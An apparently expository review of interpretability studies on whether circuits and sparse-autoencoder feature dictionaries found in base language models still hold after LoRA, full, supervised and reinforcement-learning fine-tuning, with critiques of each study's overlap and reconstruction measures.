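A route whose corruption lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.45 scores −0.25.

Prakash and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first collected the heads whose direct route to the output mattered most, then the heads that mattered most to those, and so on until they had 90 heads in four groups. They then dropped every head that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. (A head counts once for each token position at which it works, so there are slightly fewer distinct heads, out of 1,024 in the model.)

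| Group | Heads | Where they work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | Earlier mention of the box in question | Collect information about that part of the text |
| Position detectors | 20 | Box label in the question | Identify the object's place in the list |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Last token | Bring that place to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Last token | Attend to the object and copy it |

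The roles in the last column come from a separate test with pairs of prompts. Suppose the question in one prompt is about the first box in its list, and the question in another, with different boxes and objects, is about the third. The researcher copies the activations of a group of heads from the second prompt into the run on the first. If the model then outputs the third object in the first prompt's list, the group carries a position. If it outputs the object from the second prompt, the group carries the object itself. Desiderata-based component masking uses gradient descent to find which heads in a group produce the expected change in output. Around 70% of the detectors and transmitters carried position, and all 40 value fetchers carried the object. The structure readers passed none of the tests, so Prakash and colleagues named them for what they attend to.

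### The old circuit in the new models

To test reuse, Prakash and colleagues kept the same 72 heads in each adapted model and replaced every other head's output with its average. Faithfulness was 0.97 in Vicuna, 0.89 in Goat and 0.88 in FLoat. Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position got almost nothing right. The subsets of heads that carried position or object information in Llama carried the same information in all three adapted models.

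These scores are high, but the relevant baseline is 0.80. The circuit would have that faithfulness if arithmetic training had left the 72 heads exactly as good as before and the whole improvement had come from elsewhere, because it would still answer 66% of questions correctly in a model that answers 82%. It actually answered 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat, so the old circuit accounts for 7 and 6 of the 16 points that these models gained. The test also covers only attention heads. Prakash and colleagues left every MLP layer in place, so the circuit benefited from any changes that training made there.

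To locate the improvement, they introduced cross-model activation patching, which moves activations between two models on the same prompt, whereas ordinary patching moves them between two prompts in one model. They ran a question through Goat, saved the outputs of one group of heads, and used them to replace the outputs of the same heads in Llama. With the outputs of Goat's value fetchers, Llama did as well as Goat, while those of the position transmitters improved it substantially but not to Goat's level. Patching from FLoat gave the same pattern.

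Llama's later layers could use activations from Goat even though they had never received them before, so the two models must encode this information in much the same way. Patching is less good at finding where the improvement begins. Value fetchers come late in the computation and write the answer almost directly to the output, so their activations in Goat already reflect every improvement upstream. Patching them into Llama shows that the improvement is present by that stage, but it may have begun earlier.

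### Searching again

Prakash and colleagues also ran the rediscovery test, repeating the whole search in Goat and FLoat. They found 175 heads in each, which they describe as roughly a superset of the original 72.

Assume for a moment that it is an exact superset. There are then three reasonable ways to score the survival of the circuit in FLoat:

- Containment, the share of the old heads that the new circuit includes, is 72/72 = 1.0.
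- Jaccard overlap, the number of shared heads divided by the number in either circuit, is 72/175 = 0.41.
- Faithfulness, from the reuse test, is 0.88.

Researchers comparing the same two circuits could report that the circuit survived completely, that more than half of it is new, or that it survived with some loss. The low Jaccard score comes entirely from the difference in size, since a set of 72 and a set of 175 can't score above 0.41.

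The actual overlap is smaller. By Prakash and colleagues' counts, only 54 of the 72 heads reappear in the same group in Goat, and 54 in FLoat. Containment is therefore 0.75 and Jaccard overlap 0.28. Both are far above chance, because random circuits of these sizes would share about 4 heads. Five of the missing heads are still in Goat's circuit at the same token position, but they are grouped with the position transmitters instead of the value fetchers, as they were in Llama.

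The growth from 72 heads to 175 looks like the main effect of fine-tuning, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that training inserted additional components into the circuit. But path patching only ranks heads, and they had to decide how many to keep. They started from 90 in Llama and from 200 in Goat and FLoat. They also ran each circuit in every model, and the results suggest that many of the extra heads were useful all along:

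| Accuracy in | Full model | Llama's circuit (72 heads) | Goat's circuit (175) | FLoat's circuit (175) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B (full) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

In Llama, which had no arithmetic training, Goat's circuit gets 77% right on entity tracking, 11 points better than both Llama's own circuit and the whole model. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it beats the whole model because it leaves out heads that push towards wrong answers. This can't explain why it also beats Llama's own circuit, which leaves out even more heads. More likely, some of the heads "added" by fine-tuning already helped with entity tracking in the base model, and the search for Llama's circuit stopped before reaching them. Another of their tests supports this. When they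 removed all 40 value fetchers, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero but the full model still got 19%, so heads outside the circuit were already contributing or could take over.

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning made little difference to how well circuits worked. Goat's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96 in FLoat, and FLoat's has 0.93 in Goat. The lists of heads agree less well, with 113 of the 175 heads matching when compared group by group. We can't tell whether the other 62 reflect a real difference between the two methods, because nobody trained a second Goat with a different random seed and compared its circuit with the first.

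### Tasks that the base model does badly

Llama could already track entities fairly well before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that such cases understate how much fine-tuning changes a model, so they chose tasks where the model had more to learn. Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, initially scores 18% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and 16% on continuing number sequences. Full fine-tuning raises these scores to 79% and 92%.

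They also looked at a different object. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads, while Wang and colleagues compared edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another's input. A model has far too many edges to patch one by one, so they used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together:

$$\Delta L(E) \approx \left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L(x) \right|$$

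The first factor is the difference between the activations that pass along edge $E$ on a corrupted prompt and on a clean one. The second is the gradient of the loss, or how fast the loss would change if those activations changed slightly. Their product estimates the effect of patching the edge. The gradient can mislead, because a confident model may have a gradient near zero even for an edge it depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over $m = 5$ points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

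They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit and repeated the search at ten checkpoints during LoRA training. Faithfulness stayed above 70% on every task, before training and throughout. The circuits themselves did not stay the same. Write $|C_0|$ for the number of edges (or nodes, meaning components) in the first circuit and $d_t$ for the number that entered or left between checkpoint $t-1$ and checkpoint $t$. Over $n$ such steps, the change rate in percent is

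$$100 \cdot \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n\,|C_0|}$$

On three tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning builds a new circuit, mostly by rewiring components from the old one. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little. The changes became smaller as training went on.

The ratio of two to three is less informative than it seems. A node normally belongs to a circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If every node has four edges and training replaces one of them, a quarter of the old edges disappear but every node stays. Edges would therefore change more than nodes under almost any disturbance, including random noise. The change rate also adds up changes between checkpoints, so an edge that repeatedly crosses the cut-off counts each time.

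Better evidence that the edge changes matter comes from a practical use of them. Wang and colleagues picked the five layers where the most edges had changed and gave those layers LoRA updates of higher rank. On additions up to 300, this reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked five layers at random. On sequences it reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7%. If the changes were only noise, choosing layers by them should have been no better than choosing at random. (Wang and colleagues also raised the learning rate in the chosen layers, and they don't say whether they did the same for the random ones, so some of the gain may come from that.)

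Wang and colleagues compared adaptation methods in the paper's appendices, where they repeated the analysis with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that distributes the rank among matrices during training, and with IA3, which only rescales certain activations. Edges changed more than nodes under LoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3. IA3 changed both least, which they attributed to its small number of trained parameters. In a separate comparison, full fine-tuning and LoRA had very similar curves. Model size seems to have mattered more, since the change rates were highest in OPT-6.7B, the largest of three models.

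### Why the two studies disagree

Prakash and colleagues report the same circuit with additions, while Wang and colleagues report a new one. Part of the disagreement comes from the counting method. With a fixed budget of 5% of edges, each new edge must replace another, so the same training could appear as an addition in a search without a budget and as a replacement in a search with one. Wang and colleagues also found that most nodes stayed, so the two studies agree fairly well on nodes, the one thing they both measured.

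The experiments also differ in what the models were trained on. Goat and FLoat got better at entity tracking without being trained on it, as a side effect of training on arithmetic, while Pythia was trained directly on the tasks whose circuits Wang and colleagues then examined. Direct training on a task puts much more pressure on its circuit to change, apart from any effect of how well the base model did at the start.

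Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, provide some evidence on these explanations. They fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the tasks under study, and followed the circuits through ten epochs. Instead of counting edges above a threshold, they added up how much the causal effect $I$ of each edge had changed:

$$CD = \sum_{e} \left| I_{\text{after}}(e) - I_{\text{before}}(e) \right|$$

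The sum runs over all edges $e$, each of which connects two of the model's weight matrices, so it isn't distorted by edges that move back and forth across a cut-off. The distance was smaller, though still not small, for tasks that the model had already mastered, as we would expect from Wang and colleagues' argument. On a task of choosing the right pronoun for a name, the model began above 85% accuracy, but fine-tuning still replaced many of the critical components. Circuits changed even when the initial accuracy was 100%, so a task doesn't have to be difficult for its circuit to change.

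Connections in the attention layers moved much more than those in the MLPs. Chen and colleagues interpret this as skills being mobile and knowledge being fixed. Some of the gap may come from their formula, which is a sum, because each layer of these models has many more separate attention matrices than MLP matrices. If the finding holds up, it helps explain the disagreement, because Prakash and colleagues' circuit consists entirely of attention heads, which should be the least stable part, yet three quarters of it survived.

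Neither of the two original studies measured how much its results would vary between reruns. Prakash and colleagues trained one FLoat and ran one search in each model. Wang and colleagues average accuracy over five random seeds but report no comparison of circuits across seeds. They did repeat the search with 10 to 90% of the examples perturbed, and found that circuits in the pretrained and fine-tuned models were more stable than those in a randomly initialized one. This suggests that the search method is reliable, but it does not show how much two fine-tunes on the same data would differ.

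### Circuits that survive without being used

A circuit can survive fine-tuning even when the model no longer shows the behaviour that the circuit produced. Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely altered their models' underlying capabilities. It typically added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, that made a capability seem to have changed. When they trained such a model further on a task for which the hidden capability was useful, the capability returned within a few gradient steps.

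The speed is the main evidence, because a model that had really lost an ability should need about as much training to regain it as it needed to learn it. Jain and colleagues worked partly with transformers compiled from short programs, so they knew the true mechanism in advance, which helps greatly with this kind of question. But as Prakash and colleagues point out, such models are very different from real language models.

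*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a related effect in which the circuit does visibly break. The paper trained a model on corrupted data for a number-comparison task, and important attention heads dropped out of the circuit. Three epochs of training on clean data brought the original mechanism back. Head 1 in layer 9, which had dropped out, rejoined the circuit, an MLP layer regained its function, and the circuit alone recovered 88% of the full model's performance on the task. Three epochs are much more than a few gradient steps, so this could be relearning. If so, the return of the same components suggests that corruption had left enough of the old structure to make them the easiest place to rebuild the mechanism.

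The old circuit for a wrapped capability is thus a guide to what the model could do after a little more training, and a poor guide to what it does now. (Refusal training is the case where this matters most.)

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

All the studies described so far used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given text. Several studies have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, tested whether it also damages circuits less. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and searched for the circuit in the base model and in each adapted model. They searched by learning a mask over the attention heads, with a penalty that favours small circuits.

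| Model | Heads in circuit (of 576) | Base heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 | 100% | – |
| Supervised | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from the circuit sizes. The base circuit contains about half of all heads, so a random set of similar size would include about half of the base circuit. The supervised model's circuit includes barely more than that. The reinforcement learning model's circuit overlaps more with the base circuit even after allowing for chance, so the difference between the two models is not an artefact of circuit size.

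The supervised model's near-random overlap could mean that training dismantled the circuit. It could equally mean that the search is unstable and would return a rather different half of the heads if repeated on the base model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report repeating it. Faithfulness can't distinguish between these explanations, because it was above 1 for all three circuits (1.02, 1.04 and 1.12) and they give no figure for a random half of the heads.

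Rojas Nunez and colleagues made the reinforcement-learning model by training the supervised model further, so it started with any changes the supervised stage had made to the circuit. If its circuit is nonetheless closer to the base model's, reinforcement learning must have undone some of those changes. Their measurements at successive epochs fit this. The supervised model kept 63.5% of the base heads after one epoch and 59.0% after two, while the reinforcement-learning model went from 69.8% to 72.5%. But showing that reinforcement learning itself changes the circuit less would require an experiment that starts both methods from the same base model.

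The reinforcement-learning model's outputs differed more from the base model's than the supervised model's did, but its circuit had changed less. The change in outputs would therefore have been a misleading guide to which model had better preserved the original circuit.

The link to forgetting is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The circuits are for science questions, the task the models were learning, not for the abilities they forgot. Showing that circuit damage causes forgetting would require finding the circuits for the forgotten abilities and repairing them.

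### Predicting the circuit before training

If the base model's circuit is a poor guide to the adapted model's, perhaps a better guide is available without carrying out the training. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to calculate it. They start with a trial run on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate, which moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. They then extrapolate along the same direction:

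$$E_{\text{tuned}} \approx E_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta_0) + S(\theta_0 + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta$$

$E_0$ is a component's causal effect in the base model, whose weights are $\theta_0$. $S$ is the rate at which that effect changes as the weights move, and $K$ is the number of trial-sized steps equivalent to the full training. The method is the same as estimating how far a car has travelled from the average of its first and last speeds.

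To check the predictions, they fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four tasks with well-studied circuits and listed the 50 most important units in each tuned model. Only 18–26% of the base model's top 50 units were also on the tuned model's list. Using the prediction raised the overlap to 28–36%. At the level of whole weight matrices, chance would give less than 3%, so even the base model's list has some predictive value. The overlap is still much lower than the 75% of heads that survived in Goat and FLoat, although the base model could already do several of these tasks reasonably well.

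Listing the 50 most important components may exaggerate the change. Chen, Zhu and Wang estimate that the top ten account for nearly 90% of the total effect. The other 40 have small effects, so their order could easily change without much consequence. An overlap weighted by importance would show whether the components with the largest effects had stayed on the list, but the paper doesn't include one.

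The prediction also depends on the fully tuned model more than the formula suggests, through the choice of $K$. A suitable $K$ is between 0 and 10 when the base model is already good at the task, and anywhere from 10 to 80 when its performance starts near zero. Chen, Zhu and Wang found these ranges by comparing their predictions with the fully tuned model, and their automatic method of choosing $K$ also learned from such comparisons.

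One experiment tested the lists' practical value by using each to decide which matrices got higher-rank LoRA updates. On arithmetic, accuracy was 76.4% with ranks assigned at random, 83.5% with ranks based on the base model's circuit, and 100% with ranks based on the prediction. The base model's circuit therefore helped show where training should act, but it missed a lot. Ranks based on analysing the model after the trial run, without extrapolation, gave 99.6%. Extrapolation thus added only 0.4 points here, though it made a larger difference on harder arithmetic.

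### How much two searches differ anyway

Few of these overlaps come with an estimate of how well two searches would agree if the model had not changed. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (Zuo, Huang and Wang, 2026) provides most of what is needed for such an estimate, though only for whole layers. The paper's subtitle mentions path patching, but its main measurements are ablations. Zuo and colleagues switched off each layer's attention or MLP output in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changed.

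They ranked the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B in this way before and after LoRA training, using the same 100 inputs. In all five LoRA configurations, 5 of the top 7 layers stayed in the top 7. The rank of the update hardly affected the rankings, but the choice of matrices had a larger effect. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.63 when LoRA adapted the query, key and value matrices, and 0.87 to 0.89 when it did not adapt the key matrices.

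Five shared layers out of seven is a Jaccard overlap of 0.56, which the paper's other results help to put in context:

| Comparison of the most important layers | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Two random choices of 7 layers out of 24 | about 0.17 |
| LoRA models trained on different datasets | 0.40 |
| Before and after LoRA training | 0.56 |
| Same untrained base model, new sample of 30 inputs | 0.65 to 0.75 |

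The last row comes from four other models (the 3B and 7B sizes of Qwen and LLaMA) and smaller samples, so the comparison is rough. Still, an overlap of 0.56 is much closer to a realistic ceiling of about 0.7 than to a perfect score of 1, so most of the apparent change in the ranking could be sampling noise.

The rankings may agree partly because switching off a whole layer mainly measures how much the model needs that layer, with or without LoRA. Zuo and colleagues also ran a more specific test. They recorded each block's output with LoRA turned off and inserted it into the model with LoRA turned on, which removes only LoRA's changes to that output. On three datasets, 62 to 64% of the measured effect passed through the MLPs, even though LoRA had adapted only attention matrices. A circuit made up only of attention heads would miss this part of the change.

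Nobody has published a table like the one above for heads and edges. Making one would require fine-tuning one base model on the same data with several seeds, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and searching for the circuit again in each resulting model. Inserted adapters would need the same test, since none of these studies includes them. Without these results, we can't tell whether Goat and FLoat differ on 62 heads because one used LoRA and the other full fine-tuning, or because any two training runs would differ that much.

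## Whether feature dictionaries trained on the base model still work

Two searches for a circuit can return different lists of attention heads even in the same model. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because it is fixed once trained, and researchers can apply it to any activations of the right size. Training one takes a lot of compute, so many researchers reuse the base model's autoencoder on adapted models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) studies the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with autoencoders trained on its base model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) keeps a base model's autoencoder fixed and looks for features whose activity changes after fine-tuning.

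### What an old dictionary has to do

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat h$. In the common TopK version,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The Gemma Scope dictionaries instead use JumpReLU, which keeps every entry that exceeds its own learned threshold. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, and the decoder adds the constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ to every reconstruction.

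Whether a base-model dictionary still works in an adapted model involves three separate questions: whether it still reconstructs the activations, whether its features still fire on the same inputs, and whether they still have the same causal effects. Reconstruction depends on whether the old directions can be combined into the new activations, and firing depends on how the encoder responds to those activations. Causal effects depend on the model's later layers, which fine-tuning may have changed without affecting the dictionary's scores.

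Nearly all the evidence is about reconstruction, for which researchers use two measures. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the squared error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The other measure is loss recovered, the share of the damage from zeroing an activation that the reconstruction undoes.

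### Reconstruction in chat models

The result that most later work relies on comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained one dictionary on the middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version, then tried each dictionary in both models:

| Dictionary | Model | Features per token | Loss, normal → with dictionary | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
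|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 → 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 → 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 → 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 → 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |

In the chat model, the base dictionary seems almost as good as the native one, recovering 98.85% of the loss compared with 99.01%, but the measure makes both look better than they are. Its baseline replaces the activation with zeros, which gave a loss of 10.37, the natural logarithm of 32,000, the number of tokens in Mistral's vocabulary. The zeros pass through every later layer, and the model assigns equal probability to all its tokens. With a baseline this poor, a dictionary could add 0.87 to the loss, which more than halves the typical probability of the right token, and still recover 90%. Kissane and colleagues themselves call the zero baseline very unrealistic.

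The base dictionary's disadvantage is clearer in the other columns. It left 39% of the chat model's variance unexplained, compared with 31% for the native dictionary, and used a quarter more features per token. On answers the chat model wrote itself, the gap was smaller (50.3% unexplained against 45.6%), but both dictionaries did worse than on ordinary text.

These figures also exclude about 0.2% of activations, mostly at the first token of a text and at line breaks. Kissane and colleagues removed them because their norms are extreme and neither dictionary could reconstruct them in the other model. With these activations included, the base dictionary explained only 32% of the variance in the chat model's activations, although it still recovered 98.4% of the loss. Training it on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new dictionary, largely fixed this, raising the variance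 explained to 65.4% with nothing filtered out.

Transfer worked similarly in Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed in Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between the two Gemma models, whose weights differ far more than those of other base and chat pairs. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one failing pair. Transfer did not fail in the next generation, Gemma 2. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a dictionary from the Gemma 2 2B base model added 0.863 to that model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. The dictionary transferred almost perfectly, but it was not a good one, since both increases are large. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the technical report on the public collection, shows that for Gemma 2 9B, the base dictionaries increased the chat model's loss by almost as little as dictionaries trained on the chat model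 itself.

### How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning

A chat model differs from its base model, but it also normally receives different text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two effects. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each, using ordinary web text. They then changed one thing at a time:

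1. When they gave the base model chat conversations instead of web text, unexplained variance rose by about 5%.
2. When they replaced the base model with the chat model and kept the conversations, it rose by another 2 to 3%.

So about two thirds of the total drop of 7 to 8% came from the text, and the rest from fine-tuning. If an old dictionary performs badly on a chatbot's conversations, an engineer should therefore check how it performs on the same conversations in the base model. The Qwen models lost very little at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

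Native chat dictionaries did about 9% better than those trained on the base model. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the native dictionaries also had the advantage of training on chat conversations and the disadvantage of having a quarter as much training data. A fairer comparison would use a base-model dictionary trained on the same conversations.

Galichin and colleagues tested no layers beyond about three quarters of the way through each model, and transfer may be worse near the end. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, dictionaries trained on the base model worked about as well as dictionaries trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested, where the base dictionaries increased the loss noticeably more.

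Neither reconstruction measure guarantees that the features mean anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary dictionaries with dictionaries whose directions were random and frozen during training. In one comparison, the frozen dictionary explained 27% of the variance, against 81% for the ordinary one, but its best single feature predicted properties of the text with 71% accuracy, against 77%. The study also found that frozen dictionaries matched ordinary ones on the model's loss. A small increase in loss is therefore weak evidence that the old features, rather than just the dictionary as a whole, still suit the adapted model.

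Explained variance can also overstate how well a dictionary works if a few directions dominate the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an extreme example from a vision model, in which a single direction carried 96% of the variance. The dictionary's error was 1.3% of the total variance but 34% of the variance outside that direction. After fine-tuning, a dictionary could therefore lose most of what interests researchers while its explained variance hardly changed.

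### Whether features fire on the same inputs

Galichin and colleagues argue that dictionaries trained on the base model still work on the fine-tuned model because fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features, so that the same features fire in different situations. They call this feature drift. Kissane and colleagues favoured a different explanation, that fine-tuning hardly changes the activations.

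To decide between the two, Galichin and colleagues fed identical text to the base and chat models and selected the tokens where the activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then calculated two ratios:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{chat}} - \hat h_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}\rVert^2} \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

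The explained ratio (ER) was between 0.3 and 0.7. A value below 1 means that the old dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio (IR), which measures the overlap between the sets of features that fire in the two models, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since 100 features fire on each token, the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

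The first ratio is an easy test on these tokens. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are separated by a squared distance of 20% of their squared length. The selected pairs are at least about that far apart, so any dictionary with a smaller error gets an ER below 1. The selection also affects the second ratio, because activations that differ a lot will normally switch on different features. The ratios do show that the dictionary still works on the minority of tokens where similarity cannot explain its success, but they don't measure how much features drift on the other 83 to 87%.

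*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* measured the change on all tokens. It fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, in its instruction-tuned version, on four tasks separately and passed the activations through dictionaries from before the fine-tuning. The table compares the cosine similarity of the activations with that of the feature strengths at the end of training:

| Training data | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
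|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool use (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The paper interprets the gap between activation similarity (0.960) and feature similarity (0.557) as hidden semantic drift, but some of it must come from the encoder itself. If a feature has a threshold of 1.0 and its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature switches off, although the activation has barely moved. A cosine similarity of 0.96 is also a bigger change than it looks, since two vectors of equal length at that similarity differ by 28% of their length. Adding random noise of the same size to the original activations would show how far feature similarity drops without any fine-tuning. The paper has no such control, so we can't tell how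 much of the gap is specific to what the model learned.

The paper also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts early layers, based on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But it collected the ten most disrupted features for each direction of change it had flagged as unusual, so the counts only reflect that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite, since safety training, like every other task, changed the features at layer 22 much more than those at layer 7.

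Checking whether a feature's label still applies requires a more specific test than any of these. For a feature labelled "legal disclaimers", a researcher would collect the texts on which it fires most strongly in the adapted model and check whether they still contain legal disclaimers. High overlap between feature sets makes it likely that the label still applies, but low overlap does not rule it out, because a feature can keep its meaning while the model uses it less.

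### Whether features have the same effect

Refusal is a good test case for causal effects because chat models refuse harmful requests and base models mostly don't. Galichin and colleagues calculated a refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. From the dictionary trained on the base model, they then picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and found the combination of them closest to the refusal direction. For comparison, they did the same with the 64 features that responded most in the base model.

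The match was only partial, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 for the features picked in the chat model and 0.34 for those picked in the base model. Both are well above chance, since 64 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would reach at most about 0.17. When Galichin and colleagues removed the combination of features picked in the chat model from that model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as far as it fell when they removed the refusal direction itself. Adding the combination made the model refuse about half of all harmless requests. The combination picked in the base model had weaker effects. Removing it lowered safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it made the model refuse less than 5% of harmless requests.

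This is good evidence that old features can control new behaviour. Overlap with the refusal direction can't fully explain the effect, because removing a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to it would by itself leave about three quarters of the refusal component in place. The evidence that refusal consists entirely of old concepts is weaker, because a similarity of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the squared length of the refusal direction. Testing whether the rest is new would require a dictionary trained on both models, such as the crosscoders in Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

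Only 5 of the 64 features were on both lists, which Galichin and colleagues take as a sign that different features serve the same function after fine-tuning. But only the chat model's prompts were in a chat template, so the two sets of activations came from different tokens. Some of the difference between the lists could be due to the format.

A more direct test is to intervene on the same feature in both models. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Gemma 2 2B on short Python problems. Adding one feature's direction corrected 4.04% of wrong programs in the base model and 2.93% in the chat model, and they conclude that the feature remains effective. The effect has the same sign in both models, but the samples are small. The paper's percentages for the base model fit 272 wrong programs and 116 correct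 ones, so 4.04% is 11 programs. The same intervention also broke 14.66% of the base model's correct programs, or 17.

Their second result concerns a feature that detects wrong programs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong programs it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.821 in the base model and 0.772 in the chat model. This drop doesn't show whether the feature changed, because a detector that flags almost everything gets a lower F1 score whenever the model makes fewer mistakes. The base-model figures imply that the feature flagged about 381 of the 388 programs, and flagging all of them would have scored 0.824.

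*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) applied the same dictionary to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training it on mathematics. Zeroing the features that had changed most quickly damaged the model's mathematical performance, while zeroing the same number of random features did little harm. The paper takes this as evidence that training altered a small set of features tied to mathematics. But most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given text, so a random set consists mainly of features whose removal has no effect. A better control would zero features that did not change but fire on mathematics as often as the ones that did.

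### Dictionaries that go stale

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked feature dictionaries through five rounds of training. They trained each generation of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B only on text written by the previous generation, and gave a second line of models the same amount of training on real text. In both lines, they compared the original dictionary, kept frozen, with a copy they updated on each generation.

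They also worked out what a frozen dictionary should cost in a simplified case, where the dictionary is linear and keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance. Let $P_0$ be the projection onto the original $k$ directions, $P_t$ the projection onto the best $k$ directions at generation $t$, and $\Sigma_t$ the covariance of the activations at that generation. The extra error from using the old dictionary is

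$$S_t = \mathrm{tr}\left[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\right] \ge 0$$

Suppose two-dimensional activations have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it. A dictionary that keeps only the first direction has an error of 1. If fine-tuning rotates the activations by 30°, the frozen dictionary's error rises to $9\sin^2 30° + \cos^2 30° = 3$, which is 2 more than the error of an updated dictionary. This added error grows with the angle and with the gap between the two variances.

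The frozen dictionaries performed worse with each generation of synthetic training, and in Gemma the damage was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. Updating the dictionary removed nearly all of the damage to reconstruction. These results fit the idea that Kissane's transfer failed in Gemma v1 2B because the chat model had moved too far from the base model. But Gupte and colleagues report damage relative to models trained on real text, so their figures exclude any damage that ordinary training causes. Their synthetic training was also unusually destructive. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times that of its counterpart trained on real text.

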